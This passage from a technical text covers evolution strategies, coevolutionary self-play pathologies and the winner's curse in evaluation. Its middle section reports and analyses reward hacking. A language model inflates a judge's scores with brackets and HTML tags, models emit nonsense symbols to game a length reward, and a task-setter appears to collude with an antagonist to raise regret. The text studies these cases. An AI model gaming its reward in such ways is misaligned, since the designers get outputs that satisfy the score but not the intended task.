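Self-play changes the opponents as the policy changes, but *The challenge of accurate evaluation* warns that changing opponents do not by themselves guarantee overall progress. Suppose a policy's three parameters are its probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, and each variant plays only the current parent. If the parent plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, variants with more paper and less scissors score best. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no sampling error, the next parent plays 40% rock, 31% paper and 29% scissors. Once paper becomes the most common move, scissors starts to win more often than it loses, and later rock does.

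The policy therefore circles the even mix, taking about 37 rounds per lap. Each step is at right angles to the line from the even mix to the current policy, so it leaves the policy about 1.5% further from the even mix. Over a lap, that distance grows by about 70%, and after roughly three laps the policy stops playing one of the moves. Yet each new parent beats the previous one on average, so a record of scores against the previous parent would show a success in every round.

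Whole populations can also cycle through the same strategies. *Coevolution* (Blair, 2018) gives an example from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, gives way to always cooperating. That gives way to always defecting, and then tit-for-tat returns.

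The payoffs explain the cycle. In a population of tit-for-tat players, players who always cooperate earn the same 3 points per round as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. A defector then earns 5 points per round from each of them. Once defectors take over, tit-for-tat players can return if enough of them meet each other. In ten-round matches, they outscore defectors once they make up about 6% of the population.

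### Losing old skills

A policy can also lose a skill when its opponents stop testing it. Suppose early Blue teams rush for the flags near Red's base, so Red learns to collect those flags first. Later Blue teams stay on their own side, and Red scores higher by going for the flags in the middle, so the search removes the old habit. If Red then faces a Blue team that rushes, it loses the flags near its base.

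A skill can disappear even if keeping it wouldn't lower the score. When no opponent tests the skill, its parameters don't affect the score, so their updates are random. If a parameter typically moves by 0.002 per round in a random direction, it will typically be about 0.1 from its starting point after 2,500 rounds. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study when coevolutionary algorithms keep an equilibrium they have found. Their results concern strict equilibria, where a player who switches strategy alone always scores worse. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium because every move scores 0 against the even mix, so a policy can drift away from that mix without immediately lowering its score.

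Unreliable comparisons can also make a policy worse. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe a backgammon network with about 4,000 parameters that learned by a search much like an ES with a single variant. The program added Gaussian noise to the parameters and had the altered network play the current champion. If the challenger won more than half the games, it became the champion. The networks improved rapidly and then declined. Blair and Pollack attributed the decline to challengers that won by luck, because it may take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar backgammon players is better.

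They therefore had each pair of networks play every sequence of dice rolls twice, with the order of play reversed the second time, and moved the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger. At first, a challenger had to win three games out of four. The champion's win rate against PUBEVAL, a strong public backgammon program, rose from zero to about 33% after 20,000 generations and then faltered again. If games are independent, a challenger that wins only 45% of its games against the champion will still win at least three out of four about 24% of the time, but at least seven out of eight only about 2% of the time.

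Blair and Pollack raised the requirement to five out of six and later to seven out of eight. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL. It also made almost steady progress against networks saved at generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, a test that would have revealed a cycle. In this case, more reliable comparisons were enough to stop the decline without using past opponents in training.

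### What a store of past opponents repairs

Keeping past opponents in the pool helps when a policy has lost a skill that they test. If the pool still contains a Blue team that rushes for the nearest flags, a Red policy that neglects those flags loses points. The coevolutionary ES of Klijn and Eiben uses recent parents as past opponents. Researchers call a pool of winners from earlier generations a hall of fame.

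When policies cycle, the benefit depends on what the designers keep at the end. Suppose a search over the three fixed moves of rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and stores every policy it produces, and each new policy is a best response to the whole store. The new policies still cycle from paper to scissors to rock, but the shares of the three moves in the store approach one-third each. A player who picks a stored policy at random before each round therefore plays close to the equilibrium. The newest policy alone is still as exploitable as always playing rock, and an ES normally returns only its newest parent.

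A short store can make the cycle worse. If each variant in the earlier example plays the last five parents instead of only the current one, the policy's distance from the even mix grows by about 5% per round instead of 1.5%. The older parents lie further back on the circle, so the policy keeps adapting to opponents it has already moved away from.

A store also cannot supply an opponent that the search has never produced. If no Blue team has ever rushed for the nearest flags, a thousand stored Blue teams will not test Red's defence against that rush. A flaw in the game engine also remains, whoever the opponents are.

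### Mediocre stable states

Two policies may stop improving because no small change to either one improves its results against the other. Ficici and Pollack described such mediocre stable states in 1998. Suppose both teams in the flag game collect only the five flags on their own side, and every match ends 5–5. A skilled Red raid on Blue's flags would win 7–3, but every variant close to Red's current policy raids clumsily, loses a flag near home in the meantime, and loses the match. The same is true for Blue, so the search keeps both teams close to their current policies. Two excellent teams could also draw every match, so the score alone cannot distinguish them from these mediocre ones. Measuring exploitability could, since a skilled raider beats either of the cautious teams.

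Besides the motionless games in Boxing and Combat Tank, Klijn and Eiben found a stalemate in Basketball Pong in which one player kept playing and catching the ball, so the other could never reach it. The Boxing policy learned to move backwards to avoid punches, which prevents it from losing points but doesn't score any. This may help explain why two such policies stood still.

Blair and Pollack explain how such habits reinforce themselves. Once players do best in a certain style of game, they gain by steering matches towards it. As more matches follow that style, skill in it helps more and skill in other positions matters less. Two players can become specialists in a small part of a game and remain weak everywhere else. Blair and Pollack call this collusion, and they also use the term for repeated draws and for players who take turns giving each other easy wins. The players don't have to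 intend any of this, since the scores alone can keep the pattern going.

They suggest that backgammon resists collusion because it has no draws and its dice keep putting players in unfamiliar positions. Coevolution may turn out differently in a game without these features. *Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape*, by Ebner, Watson and Alexander, found that coevolution in a simple hill-climbing model could lead to stasis, cycles or an arms race, depending on the conditions.

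A store of past parents offers little help if they all used the same cautious strategy. Another approach is to control the learning process. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) adds a higher-level controller to natural evolution strategies and tests it on games such as Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. If both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone, so the poorer outcome is stable. With the controller, the players' final probabilities of cooperating were 0.991 and 1.00. This is encouraging, but designers know which outcome they want in Stag Hunt, whereas they may not know that better play exists in a large game.

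### Collusion in PAIRED

Collusion can also arise when the score rewards one learner for another's success. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains one policy on tasks set by another, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They wanted tasks that were hard but possible. If the task-setter earned points whenever the learner failed, it could build mazes with no way through.

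PAIRED therefore trains three policies. The task-setter chooses an environment, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it. The protagonist is the policy that the designers want to improve. Its score is subtracted from the antagonist's:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

The task-setter and the antagonist both receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The task-setter gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets a high reward for a maze that only the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the task-setter has to find a harder one.

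PAIRED's protagonists solved a hand-designed labyrinth that was not part of training in 40% of trials. Agents whose task-setter had been rewarded only for their failures solved it in 10% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes never solved it. All of these agents were trained with PPO, a gradient-based method, rather than an ES.

Dharna and colleagues report that training failed when Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with the task-setter changing the resistance of a joint during the episode. It failed because the task-setter appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. Suppose the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 70 under equal conditions, for a regret of 10. If the task-setter helps the antagonist and hinders the protagonist, the scores might become 90 and 20. The regret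 rises to 70, although neither agent has become more skilful.

The researchers did not establish exactly how the task-setter distinguished the agents. One possibility is that the agents began to visit different situations, such as different robot positions, and the task-setter learned to apply stronger forces in those typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to situations that the task-setter could recognise. Neither explanation requires the antagonist and task-setter to communicate, since both gain whenever the difference grows.

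In a similar setting in the published paper, the task-setter applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step. PAIRED's protagonists coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents whose task-setter was rewarded only for their failures. This design therefore risks collusion but does not always lead to it.

The task-setter has less room to do this with mazes, because it finishes the maze before either agent moves, and both agents then face the same one. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if the three policies reach an equilibrium in which the task-setter and antagonist together make a best response to the protagonist. But their definition of regret assumes that both agents face the same environment, and regret is a fair comparison only when they do. If the task-setter had to fix the whole sequence of forces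 in advance and apply it to both robots, it could no longer treat them differently within an episode.

### Private conventions

In cooperative games, a score can be misleading when the partners have trained together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Partners who train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. If two players from separate training runs have each settled on one of those nine at random, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

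A search that gives both partners the same policy will tend to miss this. If the policy chooses lever i with probability pᵢ and that lever pays rᵢ, the average score is

F = Σᵢ rᵢ pᵢ²

The slope for each probability is 2rᵢpᵢ, so the score rises fastest when the policy increases the probability of a lever it already chooses slightly more often than the others. A small random lead among the nine levers therefore grows until the policy always chooses one of them. Hu and colleagues used gradient-based training, but an ES with a single shared team score climbs the same function.

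Real conventions can be more elaborate. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints about colour or number. They work together to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two players who use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". The hint works between them but misleads a partner who doesn't know the convention.

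Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents separately with the same method, varying the network's design and the random seed. The agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, averaging 23.97 points. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the average fell to 2.52 because very little of that skill transferred to new partners.

Private conventions can also arise without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi using CFR, an algorithm that gradually reduces each player's regret. The runs learned different conventions, and players whose conventions differed failed to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) poses a similar problem for language models, in a tiny Hanabi game with two equally good conventions and a safe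 alternative.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels parts of the game that are interchangeable. In Hanabi, the five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the rules. During training, each partner sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a rule about "blue" no longer works. If φ is a relabelling, the objective is

J = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where E is the average over all relabellings, and π¹ and π² are the partners' policies. With Other-Play, the average between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the score with familiar partners stayed at 23.93. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised the average between strangers to 22.07.

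Relabelling cannot remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that policies trained to avoid special conventions fail with partners who rely on them.

In a more direct test, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 card decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other training runs that differed only in their random seeds, so good results with similar agents did not ensure good results with people.

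### Winning against weak opponents

A policy that always plays rock wins most of its games in the pool of ten because the scissors players are predictable. Whether this is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted.

One can argue that always playing rock is good play, because the designers chose the pool and the policy found the best response to it. Adapting to an opponent's weaknesses is a normal part of competition. If the task is to play a tournament against these same ten players, the even mix would give up 0.5 points per round for protection against opponents who will never appear. In that case, the score measures what the designers want, and always playing rock is the right answer.

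Always rock can be called an exploit if the objective is broader, such as playing well against anyone. It has a higher fitness than the even mix, 0.5 against 0, but its worst possible result is −1 instead of 0. If the designers repaired the pool by including equal numbers of all three players, both policies would average 0. Under the broader objective, always rock therefore meets all three conditions for an exploit, and the unbalanced pool is the loophole.

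The same distinction applies to private conventions, which are fine for a swarm of drones that will only ever fly together but not for an agent that has to cooperate with strangers. Many designers don't state which partners or opponents their policy is meant for. They train against whatever opponents they have and then describe the result as skill at the game. It is correct to report that always rock averages 0.5 against these ten players. The weak pool is a flaw only when that score is used to claim, incorrectly, that always rock plays rock-paper-scissors well.

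## Whether evolution strategies exploit scores more or less than gradient-based learning

A gradient-based learner trained against the ten rock-paper-scissors players would also end up always playing rock, because the weakness is in the pool of opponents. An ES and a gradient-based method can still differ in how often they reach a given loophole. There is one argument that ES reaches loopholes more often and another that it reaches them less often. The most direct experiment so far used language models, not games.

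### The smoothing argument

The argument that an ES exploits less has two premises:

1. An ES climbs the smoothed score, an average over policies near the current one.
2. Exploits occupy narrower regions of parameter space than honest solutions do.

If both are true, a narrow exploit adds little to the average, and the search tends to pass over it. Lehman and colleagues showed this effect on an artificial landscape with no exploit, where fitness rises to the right but several small peaks lie on the way. With σ = 0.16, an ES passed over the small peaks and reached the highest area. With σ = 0.048, it moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the first peak, as finite differences did. The averaging helped only when the noise was wide compared with the peaks.

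In a large network, the noise may be too small to help. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the ES gradient approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks fast enough as networks grow. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* suggests that ES may work because it follows this ordinary gradient, in which case smoothing would give it no special protection. Neither result shows what happens at a particular σ. In the language-model experiments of Dailey and colleagues, the noise was large enough to make nearly every variant worse than its parent late in training, yet directions that did well at short distances also tended to do well at long ones. Wide noise may therefore often move the search in the same direction as narrow noise.

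### Are exploits narrow?

The best evidence that exploits are narrow comes from gradient-based training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. A model with half a billion parameters learned to raise its scores by adding brackets and HTML tags, while its share of correct answers fell. The reward gradient grew steeper as the hacking began.

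Ackermann and colleagues then penalised steep gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions, where small parameter changes matter less. Final accuracy was 41.0% with the penalty and 20.7% without it. A model three times as large started at 37.5% and finished at 67.8% with the penalty, but at 1.9% without it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports less reward hacking in image generators after flattening the reward. These results support the premise, but they also show that gradient-based training can seek flat regions, so any protection that flatness offers is not unique to an ES.

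Ackermann and colleagues warn that a preference for flat regions could cause reward hacking if the scorer has a flat but incorrect maximum. They did not encounter one, but games can easily contain them. Suppose a policy steers a boat with a single number, and the game treats any number above 1 as 1, which means hard right. Playing as intended requires a number between 0.2 and 0.4 and earns 10 points. A bug awards 5 points for steering hard right, and all other steering earns nothing. The table compares policies that output 0.3 and 5 when parameter noise spreads their outputs by different amounts.

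| Standard deviation of the output | Smoothed score of honest play | Smoothed score of always steering hard right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With the wider noise, most variants of the honest policy miss the narrow range they need, but nearly all variants of the other policy still steer hard right. An ES that started from honest play would therefore move to the exploit, even though it scores half as much, while a method that followed the policy's own score could stay with honest play. The tic-tac-toe move that crashed other programs was probably a similarly easy exploit, since any sufficiently distant square would work.

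The premise is therefore plausible for exploits that need a precise sequence of actions, but false for those that need only an extreme or constant output. Skilled, honest play can also occupy a narrower region of parameter space than an exploit. In Lehman and colleagues' narrowing-path landscape, wide noise kept the ES away from the best solutions.

### Training a language model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues compared reward hacking under the two kinds of training in work they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on length:

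R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

They measured length in characters and rescaled the reward so that 1 was perfect and 0 meant a difference of 2,000 characters. Training used two questions, including "Solve: 3+5=". The test used eight others, such as "What is the capital of France?", with 20 sampled answers to each.

The gradient-based method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO can also penalize the model for moving away from the original, as measured by the KL divergence, which is how much the two models' probabilities for the next piece of text differ. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Qiu and colleagues tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1. For the ES, they tried three values of σ and used no penalty. Both methods generated 30 answers per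 question in each of 1,000 rounds, and they repeated each setting with four random seeds.

Reward hacking here means that a model gave short answers made of nonsensical symbols instead of words. The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85, and ± shows the standard deviation across runs. The averages exclude runs in which the model hacked the reward.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Reward hacking |
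|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The ES earned similar rewards with less variation between runs and, in most comparisons, stayed closer to the original model. The evidence on hacking is weaker. The published table marks the settings at which GRPO hacked the reward, but not how many of the four runs did so. Even if none of the 12 ES runs hacked the reward, the true hacking rate for ES could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

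The definition of hacking also leaves out some exploits. If a model answers "Tokyo" when asked for the capital of France, it earns full marks because "Tokyo" is as long as "Paris", but this doesn't count as hacking because "Tokyo" is a word, not a string of symbols. Qiu and colleagues used KL divergence as an indirect measure of whether a model could still answer questions, and report that the two correlate strongly.

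The conciseness experiment is also limited because nonsense can never score higher than a correct answer of the right length. It therefore tests which of several equally high-scoring solutions a search finds on its way to shorter answers. In the flag game, the pick-up exploit earns 19 times as much as carrying every flag home, so switching to the exploit raises the score even after a search has found the intended way to play. The conciseness experiment provides no evidence about exploits that score higher than the intended behavior.

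### The penalty and other explanations

The penalty settings do not explain why GRPO hacked the reward and the ES did not, because the ES had no penalty and GRPO sometimes hacked the reward even at β = 0. With a moderate penalty (β = 0.0167), however, GRPO did not hack the reward and earned 0.911, which is hardly different from the best ES result given the variation between runs. The ES had the practical advantage of not needing a penalty. Only four of the eleven values of β kept GRPO's average reward above 0.85, and at two of those it sometimes hacked the reward.

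GRPO's results also depended on the learning rate. In additional runs, its rewards stayed close to the original model's at the two lowest learning rates, whatever the penalty, and exceeded 0.85 only at the highest rate with little or no penalty. GRPO therefore hacked the reward when it was optimising hard, and an ES with larger steps or more rounds might also have begun to do so. The best ES setting still missed the ideal length by about 160 characters on average, so it had room to optimise further.

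When generating training answers, each ES variant always chose the most probable next piece of text, while GRPO chose at random according to the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this randomness gives GRPO more chances to produce a nonsensical symbol, which training can then reinforce. They also offer the smoothing argument, which is independent of this one, but the experiment cannot separate the two. Adding noise to the parameters of the hacked GRPO models could help separate them. If those models kept their high rewards, the hacked solutions would not be narrow, and smoothing would be a poor explanation.

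### Independent tests

Six of the nine researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of a technology company, and their conference poster promotes both the free "ES-at-Scale" software library and the method's "less tendency to reward hacking". They have an interest in the result, so tests by other groups are especially valuable. Several such tests appeared in 2026, but they mainly measure accuracy and the loss of old abilities.

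Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the ES program of Qiu and colleagues to train two smaller models on four reasoning tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On the number puzzle Countdown, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with the ES. Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same model and puzzle, with 37.3% for the ES and 31.0% for the best gradient-based method. Abdi and colleagues also tested the model on an unrelated task as it learned Countdown. Accuracy on that task stayed stable with GRPO but fell by about 10% from its best level with the ES, even though Countdown performance had stopped improving.

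Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used an ES and GRPO without a KL penalty to train a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in succession. After the first task, the ES had changed the model's answers on that task slightly less than GRPO had, which broadly agrees with Qiu and colleagues. But training on one task also changed the answers on other tasks, and relative to the change on the trained task, this change was 2.3 times as large for the ES as for GRPO, although it varied widely between runs. Hoy and colleagues conclude that ES does not always keep KL divergence low.

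They explain the side effect as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the reward, so nothing stops chance movements from accumulating there. With d parameters, T rounds, n variants and learning rate α, the expected distance from the start is about

α √(dT/n)

For four billion parameters, 100 rounds, 30 variants and α = 0.00075, this gives a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.28, while GRPO moved only 1.00. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that ES moved four models more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but its held-out evaluations showed that such large movements need not cause severe forgetting.

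Forgetting, however severe, is a side effect rather than an exploit, because losing an ability earns no points. None of these studies repeated the conciseness test, so only one experiment supports the finding that an ES hacks the reward less often.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares exploits more directly, but with a different kind of evolutionary search. It measured the share of loopholes in sets of regulations that different methods found, including reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt, which evolves written instructions and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Neither of these two was consistently better. On historical regulations, reinforcement learning found 61% and EvoPrompt 53%. On fictional ones, EvoPrompt found 59% and reinforcement learning 52%, and on a synthetic set they were about equal.

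### Delayed rewards, huge rewards and crashes

The argument that an ES exploits scores more starts with how delayed rewards are counted. Many gradient-based methods use discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose honest play earns one point every ten steps, and a loophole gives 1,000 points after 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, honest play is worth about 9.5 points at the start and the loophole 0.04. An ES that adds up all the rewards in a 1,000-step episode gives honest play 100 points and the loophole 1,000.

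Some methods also clip rewards, usually to the range from −1 to 1, so that a payoff of 1,000 counts as 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards in their Atari experiments, and they believe this made policies pursue large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. Their best Space Invaders policy hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, a policy picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them for points, but it could not detect when the invincibility ran out. These points came from the games' normal rules, so whether the behaviour is an exploit depends on the objective.

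Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let episodes continue after the player lost a life, so that policies could learn strategies spanning several lives. The preprint reports that the player loses a life with each jump in the Q*bert baiting cycle. If so, the cycle depended on this choice, because the policy could have baited an enemy only once if each episode had ended with the first lost life.

These differences come from common settings, not from the algorithms themselves. A designer can discount or clip the rewards before adding them up for an ES, and can train a gradient-based policy without doing either. Ranking the variants in an ES also limits the influence of a single huge score. Clipping does not always prevent exploits. If a capture earns 5 points and a pick-up earns 1, clipping makes them equal, so repeated pick-ups become relatively more attractive. Discounting also does little against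 exploits that give small rewards frequently, such as repeatedly damaging regenerating shields in StarCraft II.

An ES may be more likely than a gradient-based learner to exploit crashes that the scorer counts as wins. A gradient-based learner needs a record of the situations and actions that led to a reward, so it cannot learn from a match if the crash destroys that record. An ES can still learn from the match because it does not need the record. The difference disappears if the record survives, as it would if only the opponent's program failed.

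### Robust to noise but fragile at the start

The fragile Breakout and Q*bert policies of Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that policies that tolerate parameter noise do not necessarily cope well with changes in the game. An ES may therefore be no less likely to rely on exploits that work only under precise conditions. The Breakout policy averaged 105.7 points over its 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 158.

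The policies were fragile even though training games, like test games, began with up to 30 random idle moves, possibly because each variant played only one game per round. A variant that got a favourable start could rank above one that would do fairly well from many starts.

This is good evidence that ES training does not ensure robustness to starting conditions. It is weaker evidence against the smoothing argument, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not measure how well these policies tolerated parameter noise. The Q*bert bug might have been hard to trigger from most starts but easy for many policies with similar parameters to trigger from the right one. In that case, smoothing would not remove the exploit. The experiment also included no gradient-trained policies, so it does not show that ES policies are more fragile than others.

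### From language models to multi-agent games

Language models differ from game policies in ways that could affect the comparison. The model that Qiu and colleagues trained could already answer questions, so its starting parameters were close to a solution that didn't exploit the score, and a KL penalty could keep GRPO near them. A game policy usually starts with random parameters, and a penalty for leaving them would only preserve bad play. The conciseness scorer also stayed the same during training, while in self-play the opponents change, which can open or close a loophole.

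Studies by Klijn and Eiben and by Sarkar and colleagues compared scores and training speed in multi-agent games, but neither measured how often the methods exploited a flaw. The known cases of exploitation in StarCraft II and hide-and-seek involved gradient-based learning, but that method is also more common, so these cases are weak evidence of which method exploits flaws more often.

Smoothing might help somewhat more in games if the search perturbs every player at once. Each variant would then meet a slightly different opponent, so an exploit that works against only one exact opponent would lose much of its value. All the variants could still exploit a flaw in the game engine. The language-model experiments do not show whether robust parameters help against new opponents.

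### A controlled comparison

A more decisive test would train policies by both methods on the same game, in which the researchers had planted loopholes. In the flag game, for example, putting a flag down on a certain square could count as extra captures. The researchers could make the loophole easier to trigger by having it work on more squares or more turns. They would know exactly when a policy used it and could calculate each policy's score without it.

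They would also need to measure the loophole's width in parameter space. They could deliberately train some policies to use the loophole, make 1,000 noisy copies of each and count how many still triggered it. Doing the same with honest policies would show whether exploits are narrower than honest play.

| What to vary | Possible settings | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | ES with wide noise, ES with very narrow noise, PPO, PPO with a penalty on steep gradients | Does smoothing reduce exploits, and can gradient-based training do the same? |
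| Width of the loophole | 5%, 50% or 95% of noisy copies still trigger it | Does smoothing help only against narrow exploits? |
| Size and delay of the payoff | Half or ten times the honest score, early or late in the match | Do large, late payoffs attract an ES more? |
| Treatment of rewards | With and without discounting and clipping, for both methods | Does the difference come from these settings? |
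| Opponents | A fixed pool, then self-play | Does the result hold when opponents change? |

The methods should have equal computing power and the same budget for choosing their settings. A second comparison with equal numbers of games would be useful, since an ES may need more games but less computation for each. Reliably detecting a difference between exploit rates of 20% and 50% would require about 40 runs per setting, ten times as many as in the conciseness experiment.

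Experiments should compare policies that play equally well once the loophole's points are removed, because a method that learns almost nothing will also find few exploits. If the smoothing argument is correct, ES with wide noise should use narrow loopholes less often than ES with very narrow noise, and this advantage should shrink or reverse for wide loopholes. If undiscounted and unclipped scores are the main cause of exploits, PPO trained on undiscounted, unclipped scores should find large, late rewards about as often as ES does.

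The researchers could then close each loophole and continue training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that planted loopholes mainly test whether a method can find an exploit, while realistic regulations also test whether it keeps adapting after someone closes a loophole. A game with several loopholes, closed one at a time, could measure both.

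## Measuring the chosen policy again with fresh games and unseen opponents

The highest score in a search usually overstates how good its policy is, even when the scorer has no loophole. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Match results depend partly on luck, such as the starting positions and the opponents' random moves, so picking the highest score selects for luck as well as skill. That luck does not carry over to the next match.

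### The luckiest of 800

Suppose 800 policies are equally good and each plays one game. Luck adds a normally distributed error to each score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only about one score in 740 is more than 3 points too high, but among 800 scores there will be about one of these on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest error among n scores:

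κ = (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 800, κ is about 3.2, so the winner appears about 3.2 points better than it is, even though all the policies are equally good. The exaggeration is below 2.5 points in fewer than 1% of such searches.

It also grows with batch size, from 1.4 with eight policies to 4.9 with a million. The best score in each round will therefore rise when the designers enlarge the batch, even if play does not improve.

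Real policies differ in skill, which reduces the exaggeration. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. If true skill has standard deviation s, and luck has standard deviation e and is independent for each policy, their result for the average exaggeration simplifies to

κe² / √(s² + e²)

With 800 policies and s = e = 1, the best score is about 4.5 above the average policy's skill, but the policy that earned it is only 2.25 above. The most skilful of the 800 is about 3.2 above, so the search has probably missed it. The best score therefore overestimates the chosen policy's skill by 2.25 and the best available skill by 1.3. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates these two comparisons. A claim about how well the chosen policy plays should use the first.

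The variants in one round of an ES differ only by small random changes, so luck often affects their scores more than skill does. If s is 0.1 and e is still 1, the winner is only 0.03 better than average, and its score is almost 3.2 higher than its true skill.

### Playing 25 fresh games

The remedy is to score the winner only on new games. If it plays 25 games with new random seeds, their average has no upward bias, because those games played no part in choosing the policy. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, so it will be within about 0.4 of the policy's true value 95% of the time. The table compares this method with other ways of reporting the result of a search among 800 equally good policies.

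| Reported score | Total games | Average exaggeration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's original score | 800 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| The winner's average over 25 fresh games | 825 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The winner's average over its original game and 25 fresh ones | 825 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| The highest average after the top ten each play 25 fresh games | 1,050 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| The highest average after all 800 each play 25 games | 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

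Playing more games during the search reduces the bias in the highest average but does not remove it. Even after 20,000 games, that average is further from the policy's true average score than the average from 25 fresh games usually is. If researchers use the fresh games to choose among the top ten policies, they need another set of games to measure the one they choose.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. This resembles saving whichever version of a policy has scored best so far, though it is not an ES. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test that started from a good instruction, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while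 accuracy on the other questions fell by 2.2.

Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but Hu and Tang note that this is still as large as a typical gain. A small fresh test can therefore be unbiased but too imprecise to detect a modest improvement.

Fresh games also have to differ from each other. One of the ES policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested on Q*bert got the same score in all 30 games, although each game began with a random number of idle moves. The idle moves apparently made no difference to this policy, so the 30 games gave little more information than one.

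Fresh games also don't reveal a loophole in the scorer, so finding one requires testing the scorer itself. A Red policy that keeps picking up and dropping the same flags will score just as highly in new matches. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that the same problem arises when analysts use a biased predictive model to estimate how well a decision rule will work. The estimate stays biased even if they choose the rule on one set of data and evaluate it on another.

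### The centre, its variants and separate training runs

An ES normally returns the policy at the centre of its search distribution, which can score far above the variants sampled around it. Neither the average nor the highest score in a batch of variants measures this policy. The average estimates the smoothed score, and the highest tends to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse). Researchers should therefore state which policy they are reporting and score that policy in fresh games.

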